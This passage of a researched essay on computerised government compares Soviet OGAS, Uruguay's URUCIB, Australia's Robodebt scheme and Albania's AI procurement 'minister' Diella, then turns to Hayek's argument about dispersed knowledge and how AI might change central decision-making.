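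The finance ministry refused because it stood to lose authority, the generals because they feared for their budget, and the owners of computers because they wanted to keep scarce machine time for themselves. "Institutional resistance" is a slightly too convenient explanation for all of these refusals, because almost any refusal by an official can count as an example of it.

Some managers had a further reason that had little to do with guarding territory. Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026), a popular history, quotes a factory manager who could not accept a proposal to reassign orders for pipe. The state set his factory's wage fund along with its orders, and narrow pipe brought in more wages. Suppose narrow pipe brought in 12 roubles a tonne and wide pipe 8, and a computer found that the country would save steel if his factory swapped 1,000 tonnes of narrow pipe for wide and another mill made the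 narrow pipe. His wage fund would lose 4,000 roubles, and he would have no way to make up the difference. Even perfectly accurate data would not have enabled him to accept the proposal. He said that doing so would mean reforming the entire management system.

### Money, machines and design

Cost is the most obvious rival explanation. A hundred billion roubles was an enormous sum, and nobody could check the forecast savings. Garbuzov's motives are hard to separate, because he had more to lose from the network than any other minister and it was also his job to object to expensive projects.

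The Soviet Union was also short of computers. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing, cites a January 1970 census that found 5,500, compared with 62,500 in the United States. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which the government set up in 1963 to design an automated management system for the economy, received its first computer in 1967 and had to put it in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two machines. At about the same time, the CIA listed 350 Soviet computer centres that might become nodes of a national system. Few of them had more than one computer, and none was connected to a network.

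With one computer each, Glushkov's 200 regional centres would have needed less than 4 percent of the country's computers. If each had needed a BESM-6, one of the best Soviet models, they would have taken more than half of the roughly 350 built over twenty years. The shortage would therefore have made the network slow and probably disappointing, but it did not rule out starting it. It also strengthened the ministries' resistance, because a ministry with few good computers had more reason to keep them.

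Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, a review of Peters's book, points to the design of OGAS, which it calls complex, rigidly directed and almost the opposite of the flexible networks then being developed in the West. This explanation is less convincing, because the plan let any terminal contact any other, and a rigid design would have mattered mainly once the network was built. Some liberal economists, who had no ministry to protect, had a better objection. They thought OGAS would give the centre too much control. Even Glushkov seems to have wavered. The American research organisation RAND reported that he called an overall network premature, although he had just lost the argument and may well have said so to save what he could.

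The systems the Soviet Union did build support Gerovitch and Peters. The military had its own network. *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR* (2022), which draws on archival documents, traces how officials repeatedly adjusted the national design until it became a calculating system for the State Planning Committee alone. Some enterprises also got their own systems. In a declassified paper, the CIA found that most of the others had only limited computing services, and that even the larger shared centres usually had to enter data separately for each operation. The government was evidently willing to buy computers as long as each organisation kept its own. This pattern is not proof, because separate systems are also easier to build. But neither the cost of OGAS nor the shortage of machines explains why the defence ministry refused to share a network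 it was already building.

*A lost cyber utopia* quotes Gerovitch's observation that the cyberneticians wanted to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". Peters finds that by the early 1970s Soviet cybernetics, once a cause for reformers, had come to reaffirm the Party's centralised management.

### A president's favourite figures

Uruguay emerged from twelve years of military rule in March 1985. The new president, Julio María Sanguinetti, had no computers in his offices and asked an engineer, Víctor Ganón, for ideas. Ten years earlier, as a student in London, Ganón had read Beer's lecture *Fanfare for Effective Freedom* and told his wife that Uruguay ought to do something similar. He now found Beer's address in *Who's Who* and wrote to him. Ganón recalls in *Stafford Beer y URUCIB* that Beer replied that he had been waiting twelve years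 for a letter like his.

The system, URUCIB (from "Uruguay" and "cybernetics"), took shape at a meeting between Beer and Sanguinetti on 3 July 1986. Sanguinetti showed his visitors a folder that the central bank sent him every month and stopped at a page near the end that listed the milk arriving at the national dairy cooperative, cattle slaughtered, bus tickets sold in Montevideo, building permits, cement, fuel, electricity and fish catches. He said that these were his favourite indicators because he was a politician and wanted to know how people felt, and that he had staff to study the money supply.

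Beer was delighted, as he had feared that technocrats interested only in large financial aggregates would take over the project. Bus ticket sales are a cruder measure of the public mood than the meters he had planned for Chile, but people could have rigged the meters by turning a knob.

URUCIB collected figures from other organisations' computers and sent them to the presidency over the telex network, which engineers had adapted for data. A dedicated personal computer there ran Ciberfiltro, the counterpart of Chile's Cyberstride, and sent any warning directly to a "Management Centre" in the president's suite. In principle, Sanguinetti could learn what had happened the day before. Ganón says the same process in Chile could take more than two weeks.

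URUCIB took its network, statistical filter, viable system model and special room from Cybersyn, but Ganón's list of its components doesn't include the economic simulator. The source of the measures changed more. Beer wanted every index to come from flow charts of production, as in Chile. Ganón's team also wanted figures from the central bank and the economics ministry, and argued that Beer's method ignored markets and customers. This was a fair criticism, since a cement plant can run perfectly and have no buyers. But drawing up the flow charts had been the only stage at which Chile's engineers were supposed to get workers' agreement on what to measure, and central bank figures could be used without consulting anyone in a plant.

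Ganón describes no workers' committees, no agreed recovery times and no training for the people whose output the system tracked. In 1987 Beer urged the team to include "democratic and social" indices when the room opened because, he said, people might otherwise see the project as antidemocratic or technocratic and oppose it. In Chile he had treated participation as part of the design. He also asked that warnings reach the president's centre without delay or censorship. His theory allows this for national figures, but it also requires that lower levels be the first to hear warnings about their own figures, and URUCIB had no such levels.

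By late 1987 Beer had asked the team to call him a consultant instead of co-director, and predicted that the project would take many years. It was ready in August 1988, and Sanguinetti began using it that October.

Accounts differ on what happened to URUCIB next. Ganón says the next president, Luis Alberto Lacalle, used it throughout his term. José-Carlos Mariátegui writes in *Hidden Histories of Technology and Cybernetics in Latin America* (2026) that the government gradually dismantled it after the change of administration in 1990. Both could be true if Lacalle kept consulting a system that was losing its staff and data. Ganón has an obvious interest in saying the system stayed in use, and he concedes in the preface to his memoir, *No hay gato* (2021), that the book may have something of the novel about it. But he was there, and he also names the province of Buenos Aires, Nicaragua and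 the presidency of Argentina as other governments that installed the software. URUCIB was the first software Uruguay exported.

### Beer's other Latin American projects

Mariátegui's research also covers Beer's work in several other countries. In Peru, a government institute called CENTRO drafted a real-time control system for state enterprises, similar to Cybersyn. Carlos Senna de Figueiredo, who helped draft it, had worked on the Chilean project and fled Santiago on the day of the coup.

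In Mexico in 1983, Beer spent more than a year trying to improve food distribution while "aviators", Mexican slang for officials who land at the office only to collect their pay, pocketed the money. He concluded that the way the institutions were built normally produced corruption. Better information would not have helped much, since many of the people who would have received it were profiting from the losses. Beer's client in Mexico was a planning ministry, which is why he was so anxious to work directly for the president in Uruguay. The Venezuelan project, Cybervenez, collapsed amid an economic crisis and the violent protests of 1989, before anyone could learn much from it.

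In *Beyond Project Cybersyn* (2025), Mariátegui argues that the projects in Uruguay and Colombia showed the viable system model's potential for "genuine organizational democracy". Colombia may be a fair example, because people there applied the model to public auditing and school reform in ways meant to support participation. But in Ganón's account of Uruguay, the system served an elected president and gave nobody else a say in what it measured, which is hard to reconcile with Mariátegui's claim.

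### Refusing, seeing and using

| | Chile, 1972–1973 | Soviet Union (OGAS, as planned) | Uruguay, from 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse to supply data | Factory managers, by delay | Ministries and the military | Agencies, but only by turning down the president's office |
| Who saw the results | Mainly CORFO and the palace | Planners in Moscow, and possibly regional centres | The president and his staff |
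| Use to those measured | Telex messages; bonus claims at one plant | Contact between terminals | None that Ganón describes |

Buckermann argues in *On Socialist Cybernetics* that a socialist state slowed the cybernetic project in both Chile and the Soviet Union. This describes OGAS well but fits Chile badly, because Flores could start Cybersyn without anyone else's permission. Managers who were slow to send their figures could delay Cybersyn but not cancel it, whereas Soviet ministries could prevent OGAS from being built at all.

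Ganón says that working from the presidency entitled his team to request data from any public body, including state enterprises and local governments that the law made largely autonomous. This right was weaker than a power to compel, but few officials would want to explain a refusal to the president. They also had little reason to refuse, because the central bank was already sending Sanguinetti his favourite figures every month and URUCIB had no power to reassign anybody's orders or wages. Uruguay's experience suggests that agencies will share data fairly readily when it is already half public and nobody can use it to take anything away from them, so it does not disprove the Soviet explanation.

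Both of the systems that governments built sent their results mainly to the centre. In Chile, CORFO apparently saw warnings before the factories did. Ganón also says that CORFO saw them first, and that it then contacted the factory if necessary. (He was not there, and presumably relied on Beer or other people's accounts.) The reason may be that the project was unfinished. But Uruguay's engineers finished their system in peacetime, with Beer advising them, and it too reported to the top. Finishing Cybersyn might not have been enough to send results to the factories first, particularly as Allende wanted the operations room next to his own office.

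Sanguinetti had the team present URUCIB to committees of both houses of the legislature, so its existence was not secret, but Ganón does not say that legislators received any of its figures. The strongest check on its use was the election of November 1989, when the opposition's candidate won the presidency and, with it, control of the system.

Chile's system stands out mainly because the people it measured could use it themselves, to send messages by telex or, at Mademsa, to argue for bonuses. OGAS might have allowed something similar, since a mill short of steel could have contacted another mill directly, but this never happened. In Uruguay, the president could see milk production as a curve on a screen, but the dairy farmers had no screen on which to see it.

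## Australia's Robodebt and the lessons drawn from Cybersyn

Uruguay's system sent figures to a president, who decided how to respond. Australia's government instead used software to decide, with very little human involvement, that particular people owed it money. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover welfare benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people.

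Robodebt's software matched records, divided and subtracted. It did not use modern AI, and a clerk could have done the sums for any one person by hand. This makes it a useful case, because nobody can blame what followed on a machine too complicated to understand. It is also unusually well documented. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview.

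### Dividing a year by twenty-six

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so someone who loses a job in March can get help in March, whatever they earned before Christmas. But employers told the tax office only how much they had paid someone and over what period, though they did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the reported period and compared each fortnight's share with what the person had declared.

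Suppose a labourer earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

| | Actual pay per fortnight | Averaged pay per fortnight | Declared per fortnight | Apparently undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights (working) | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | Not on benefit | – |
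| Last 13 fortnights (on benefit) | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 |

The software would calculate A$13,000 (13 × A$1,000) of undeclared income that never existed. Averaging also understates her pay in the first half of the year, but she gets no credit for that because she wasn't claiming anything then.

Her debt would be less than A$13,000, because she would owe only the benefit she would have lost if the income had been real. If the rules ignored the first A$100 of income a fortnight and withdrew 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar (these figures are invented), she would owe 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. The scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty of A$585, which officials called a recovery fee.

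Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the stated period, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, adds that students are particularly likely to look dishonest because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

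The Department of Human Services, which designed the scheme, had matched its records with the tax office's for years, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to look more closely. Officers examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies, and asked employers for details if the person could not explain the difference. The new plan was to review 866,857 cases from three financial years, about fourteen times as many as officers would have handled in that time. In Ashby's terms, the department had far too few responses to match the variety of people's working lives. It treated each working life as if it had no variety, which produced wrong debts.

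### Who had to prove what

The department did not have to prove that the labourer owed anything. It sent her a letter telling her to go online and explain the discrepancy. If she did not reply, or if she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the software averaged her income and raised the debt. The department did not warn her that it would use her answer this way.

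To defend herself she needed payslips, sometimes from five years earlier, although the department's website had said people needed to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some letters went to old addresses. Pilots in 2015 had already shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* reports that by 27 January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with.

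The most damaging part of the design was the rule that treated a failure to reply as proof of a debt. If the software had sent these cases to an officer, income averaging would have wasted some staff time and done much less harm. But the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge thought it self-evident that the government should have made sure it had a legal basis before demanding money, especially from people with few resources and much less information than it had.

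### Warnings that did not stop it

Beer's algedonic signal was meant to reach a higher level when the people responsible had failed to fix a problem in time. Australia had several channels that could have done this, and nearly all of them carried a warning about Robodebt.

The first warning came before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way of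 assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

Public complaints became impossible to miss after September 2016, when the department expanded from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By January the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, had written in December to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, who had the power to act, and had correctly identified averaging as a cause of the errors. The Royal Commission found that Tudge used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power in a passage that Beach quotes.

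Most people who complained never got that far. The department told its officers to direct callers back to the website, and officers who could see that a debt was wrong had no power over the rule that produced it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services then obtained a second opinion from one of its lawyers, who thought averaging was acceptable as a last resort but cited no statute or case. The department sent the Ombudsman this advice and left out the advice of 2014. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed it over and said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the figures, although the plan had always included that opportunity.

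In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report to answer journalists, academics and a Senate committee. It would probably have been easier to stop the scheme at that point if the Ombudsman had never investigated, because the scheme's critics could have said that no independent body had approved it. The Royal Commission later recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. Officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that the government had implemented this and the related recommendations by February 2026.

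People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they understood what had happened well enough to try. Several tribunal members set debts aside because an average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services recalculated the debts in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The law required officials to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but first-level decisions were not public, which made them easy to ignore. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* describes how the department declined to appeal against rulings that tribunal member Terry Carney made in 2017. An appeal would have made the reasoning public.

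The tribunal worked well for correcting one person's debt. But if it cancelled the labourer's A$5,850 debt, the next labourer with the same work history would still get the same letter. A feedback system can go on correcting single outputs indefinitely without changing the rule that produces them, particularly when most of the people affected never appeal.

Social Services took little interest in these rulings until mid-2018, when one of them prompted it to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. In draft advice in August 2018, the firm said that the law did not permit this use of averaging. Nobody asked for a final version, and the scheme continued for another fifteen months.

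### What ended it, and what it cost

Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department tried to end the first case, Masterton, by recalculating the debt as zero, as it had done with tribunal cases. The government's solicitors had told the department that averaging could not prove this debt. At their suggestion, it sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. On 19 November a minister announced that the government would stop raising debts on averages alone. The government settled the second case, Amato, soon afterwards, and the court declared that an average was not enough to establish the debt.

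The courts succeeded where the tribunal had failed mainly because a federal judge's ruling on the law would have been public rather than kept in a departmental file. Cancelling one applicant's debt also did not stop the second case. Success still took about five years from the first legal warning and depended on two people willing to sue the government.

The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. A class action that began on the day of the minister's announcement led to a settlement of a further A$112 million, which the court approved in 2021. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen, and two claimants tried to reopen the settlement.

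On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier sum. Up to A$475 million is for compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. Claimants who had repaid unlawful debts can generally choose a fixed A$1,750 or an individual assessment, which may pay much more. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that about 125,000 people would share the compensation before the end of 2026, but the estimate before the court was February 2027 for the fixed payments and July 2028 for the rest. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas the budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

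### Was anyone responsible?

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which no one can be held accountable for a decision or change it. For example, a passenger whose airline has given away her seat can complain to the gate attendant, but the attendant did not write the policy and cannot change it, and the people who wrote it will never hear her complaint. Davies argues that people are accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

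He takes from Beer the idea that an organisation stays viable by learning how its actions affect the world. An accountability sink cuts off that feedback. This may suit managers because it protects them from blame, but it also leaves them ignorant. Some accountability sinks are still useful. For example, a clerk who has no power to waive a fee cannot be bribed to waive it.

The term accurately describes what people found when they received a Robodebt letter. There was no telephone number, the debt notice did not explain the calculation, and the officers they eventually reached could not change the rule. The term fits the people in charge much less well, because investigators have named several of them and described what they did.

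The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) covered 16 current and former officials. Twelve of them breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, was responsible for 12 breaches, including failing to make sure anyone sought legal advice and creating a culture that kept problems from coming to light.

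The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had misled Social Services in 2015 by telling its officials that the scheme would not use averaging when he knew it would. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. At two important points, then, an official gave false information to people who might have stopped the scheme, so the size of the organisation does not fully explain why the warnings did not get through.

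The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corruption, and its reasons for clearing Morrison come closer to Davies's idea. The Royal Commission had held that Morrison, who had learned that the plan needed new legislation, should have asked why the Cabinet proposal no longer mentioned it. The anti-corruption commission replied that this was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission, and that ministers must rely on their departments to handle so much work. It accepted that the presenting minister was ultimately responsible for a misleading proposal, but found no personal failing. If that is right, formal responsibility sat with someone who could not reasonably have noticed the problem, which is nearly an accountability sink at the top of government. The Royal Commission's view seems stronger, since the committee gave its approval only 33 days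 after Morrison's signature, and one question would probably have exposed the contradiction.

Few officials faced serious consequences. Austaxpolicy's *Australian Public Service Commissioner releases Robodebt Code of Conduct Inquiry report* records sanctions against four serving employees, ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. Others had already resigned or retired. The two corruption findings will not lead to prosecutions because they rest partly on admissions that would be inadmissible in a criminal court.

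Even the corruption inquiry almost did not happen. In April 2024, the anti-corruption commission decided to take no action on the six referrals. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the commission found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a retired judge from outside the commission then reconsidered the decision. The investigation took place only because someone had the power to review the commission's conduct.

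How much officials knew is still disputed. The judge who approved the 2021 settlement saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. Beach, who had the Royal Commission's documents, thought the case for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing was clearly stronger from 2017 onwards. No court has tried the question, because both sets of claims settled.

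### Five lessons from Chile

*Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (Medina, 2015), published the year Robodebt began, drew five lessons from Cybersyn for algorithmic regulation. Algorithmic regulation means steering people or organisations through rules that software applies to continuously collected data. Medina called the exercise a thought experiment and accepted that parts of it were speculative, since nobody knows how Cybersyn would have worked in the long run. Robodebt is an imperfect test of the lessons because it used annual data, sometimes years old, and so fits the definition only loosely.

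Medina's first lesson is that the state matters. Robodebt supports this, but it gives no reason to expect a state's aims to be good. Chile's government wanted to keep factories running and people in work, while Australia's wanted to cut spending and catch cheats, and these aims shaped what the engineers built. The Australian government could also collect the debts it invented from people's benefits and tax refunds, which a private company could not have done.

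The second lesson is that older technologies have value, as Chile's telex machines did in October 1972. Robodebt offers some support for this. An officer with a telephone was slow, but could find out when the labourer had stopped working. The online system performed so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

Robodebt offers mixed evidence on privacy, which Medina thought prevents abuse and preserves freedom. Tudge's use of recipients' information against critics is the kind of abuse she had in mind. But averaging failed because the government knew too little about people's pay. One way to fix this would have been to collect every payslip, which would have made debts more accurate but greatly increased surveillance. Robodebt does not show how to balance accuracy against privacy.

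Medina also wanted algorithms to be transparent. Robodebt strongly supports this, but suggests that transparency is not enough. People could not challenge a calculation they had never seen, and unpublished rulings let the department carry on. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. Yet critics already understood the averaging error by January 2017, and the scheme ran for almost three more years. The Commission also suggested a body with power to audit automated decisions, but asked the government only to "consider" it.

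Robodebt most clearly supports the fifth lesson, that people should think about technology together with the social arrangements around it. The department had used matched tax data for years without causing comparable harm, because an officer investigated before the department raised a debt. Robodebt used the same data source but shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient.

Evgeny Morozov's 2014 *New Yorker* essay *The Planning Machine* had instead presented Cybersyn as a forerunner of companies that run on constant streams of data, such as Nest, a maker of thermostats that adjust to a household's habits. Morozov thought Cybersyn had at least started from citizens' needs, whereas the modern products typically started from a pitch to investors. The comparison with constant streams of data fits Beer's intentions better than the system CORFO had, which received its figures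 once a day and processed many of them late.

Robodebt barely tests Morozov's reading, because it was a government scheme that made almost no use of feedback from its results. If a Nest thermostat makes the house too cold, someone turns it up and the device adjusts. Robodebt's victims had no equivalent way to correct it, and every wrong debt that somebody paid counted towards the scheme's savings.

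## Albania's AI minister and the shift of decisions to the centre

Unlike Australia's government, which gave decisions to software and explained very little, Albania's government started with publicity. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system would take charge of public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. Fourteen months later, the government was only about to start building the procurement system in which the AI was supposed to work.

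### From chatbot to minister

The AI system, Diella (from the Albanian word for "sun"), started on 19 January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal where people apply for certificates and other public services. The state IT agency, AKSHI, built it with OpenAI language models supplied by Microsoft. The Albanian Government's page on Diella lists 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents carrying its digital seal. The portal's existing software still produced those documents, so Diella's part was smaller than the seal suggests.

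Rama presented Diella as a future minister at a Socialist Party assembly on 11 September. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that Diella would award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. Brussels Signal (2025) described a slower plan, in which ministries would lose the choice of winners "step-by-step". A week later Rama played parliament a video in which the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, read a script saying it was "not here to replace people" (Fortune, 2025). Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes.

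DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (October 2025) found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. The government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision, and an IT specialist called it "just a chatbot". IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) still said that Diella would eventually help to monitor and evaluate tenders.

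### Who answers for Diella

The official documents describe a more modest role for Diella than the announcement did. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* quotes the 12 September decree appointing Rama, whose second article makes the prime minister responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of an AI ministry called Diella. In Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the president's office explains that this article gives Rama a specific function. The Albanian Government's list of the new cabinet has sixteen ministers besides Rama and does not include Diella, although the government's website elsewhere calls it Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

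According to DW, Albania's constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person. Diella therefore has the title of minister but does not legally hold the office, and Rama is politically responsible for it. Albanians know whom to hold responsible, which was less clear to many Robodebt victims.

Legal responsibility for a particular decision is much less clear. The 2024 amendments to the procurement law permit the use of AI to draft requests for proposals, support digital auctions and similar purchasing systems, pause or restart a tender after a complaint, and monitor contracts. They do not specify which institution is liable when the software goes wrong, or who is to monitor it (Brojka, 2026, *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*). Brojka asked AKSHI and had received no reply by the time the paper came out in May 2026.

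Suppose ten companies bid to resurface a road. The software rejects six for missing paperwork and ranks the other four, and an official signs the contract with the top one. The software has made most of the choices behind what is formally the official's decision. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) calls these choices "micro-decisions" and asks how far anyone could trace them. A rejected company's complaint might also go through the same software.

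### The agency behind it

The Tirana Times describes AKSHI as an office under the prime minister's authority that runs the state's digital infrastructure. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors accused AKSHI's director and deputy director of working with a criminal group to control its tenders, according to the newspaper's *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025). A court placed both under house arrest.

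IntelliNews, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, also reports that the alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes and that the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. These are allegations, and nobody had been indicted by August 2026. In October the former director was still under investigation and had to report regularly to prosecutors, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

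Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, but the case matters for Diella because prosecutors suspect that officials shaped tender criteria to favour particular companies. If a specification demands seven years' experience with a product that only one firm sells, software that scores every bid impartially will still choose that firm. Brojka points to a related danger, that a system trained on past awards may learn to prefer companies that won them corruptly and make those preferences look objective.

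In Albania, the answer to Rivett's question about who controls the controller is the prime minister, who is responsible for Diella and has authority over the agency that built it. So far, outside checks have come from companies that appealed and from prosecutors investigating people. If the kidnapping allegation is true, someone was willing to use force to suppress those appeals, which is a good reason to protect appeals in any automated system.

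### November 2026

Rama presented a new model of procurement on 17 November 2026, according to Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). In the official account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said that the government was ready to start work on a new electronic system and that Diella "is being prepared" to offer solutions at every stage. Diella would keep a virtual file on each company, drawing on more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect documents. Diella would also supervise the writing of specifications, the setting of price limits and the evaluation of bids.

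According to the same account, humans will still make the decisions. This is a considerable retreat from having an AI award every tender. But if software supervises both the specifications and the scores, the people who sign at the end may have little left to decide.

It is unclear whether "Diella" refers to one system. In May, Brojka understood that AKSHI would buy a different AI for procurement, while Rama's speech put Diella at the centre of procurement. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second assistant, "Gjoni". The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of next year, apparently 2027.

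Rama defended the existing system with statistics. Contracts negotiated directly, without prior notice, had fallen from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent, and only 23 percent of contracts had a single bidder in 2025, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union. These are good figures, but they would not reveal the kind of fraud that prosecutors suspect at AKSHI, because a tender with rigged criteria still counts as a competition, and it counts as having several bidders if a friendly company submits a losing bid.

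Albania is already centralising procurement, and this change does not depend on AI. A new Central Purchasing Operator will plan and run tenders for the ministries, with advice from the United Nations' procurement office. A specialised buyer may well be cheaper and harder to bribe than a dozen separate ones. But it also has to learn what each ministry and hospital needs, which, according to an old argument in economics, it can never fully do.

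### What Hayek thought a planner could not know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that most of the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place, and that much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place. His example was a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper's knowledge is valuable for a few days and never appears in national statistics, because a statistician has to treat different ships, ports and weeks as if they were alike.

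Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with people who know the circumstances, and that they could learn from prices what they needed to know about everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. Beer reached a similar conclusion about head offices from Ashby's law, though he wanted to use alarms and negotiated indices for much of what Hayek left to prices.

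The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1960s that a computer could now solve the planner's equations in less than a second. This did not answer Hayek's objection that the planner would never get the numbers to put into the equations.

### How AI might gather it

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI loosens two limits on central decision-making. Local knowledge used to stay in people's heads, and a centre that received it could not have processed it all. AI can record much more of it, from messages, calls, sensors and the traces people leave as they work, and can find patterns in it that nobody wrote down. It can also process far more than head office staff could read. This weakens the case for leaving decisions with the people who hold the knowledge, and the old advantages of central decisions, such as coordination and scale,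 count for more.

Suppose a health ministry buys supplies for twenty hospitals (the figures are invented). Buying in bulk saves €3 million a year, but the ministry doesn't know what each ward needs and its mistakes cost €5 million, so it should let the hospitals buy their own supplies. If the ministry uses AI to read stock records and nurses' notes, and this cuts the cost of mistakes to €1 million, buying centrally saves €2 million overall.

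There is good evidence that software can pick up know-how of this kind. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received suggestions from an AI trained on past conversations. The agents solved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and newcomers improved much more. The best explanation is that the AI had picked up some of what skilled agents did, and the others learned it through the suggestions.

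This also changes who has bargaining power. In a 1994 paper on information and ownership, Brynjolfsson argued that when important knowledge is inseparable from a worker, giving her control of the assets that go with it can be efficient, because otherwise she has less reason to develop that knowledge. A hospital buyer with twenty years' experience is hard to overrule because she would take her knowledge with her if she left. Once the ministry has a usable copy of that knowledge, it can overrule her or do without her.

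But the same software might also help the hospitals. If they could use it to pool orders among themselves and save €2.5 million without the ministry's mistakes, local buying would again be the better option. Easier access to information makes both central control and cooperation without a centre more feasible, so a lot depends on who gets the records and the software.

### Gloves, shortages and jobs

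The usual objection to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig is that much knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot put it into words. The objection was stronger when computers needed explicit rules, but an AI that learns from examples does not need the support agent to explain what they know.

The software does need the relevant facts to be recorded. Suppose a nurse finds that a cheap brand of glove tears when her hands are wet, so she uses two pairs. The stock records show only that the ward is using more gloves, and the software may order more of the same brand. Better recording could fix this. The problem is harder to fix when nobody has the knowledge yet. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown. If every hospital has to use the same glove, nobody will find out that another is better.

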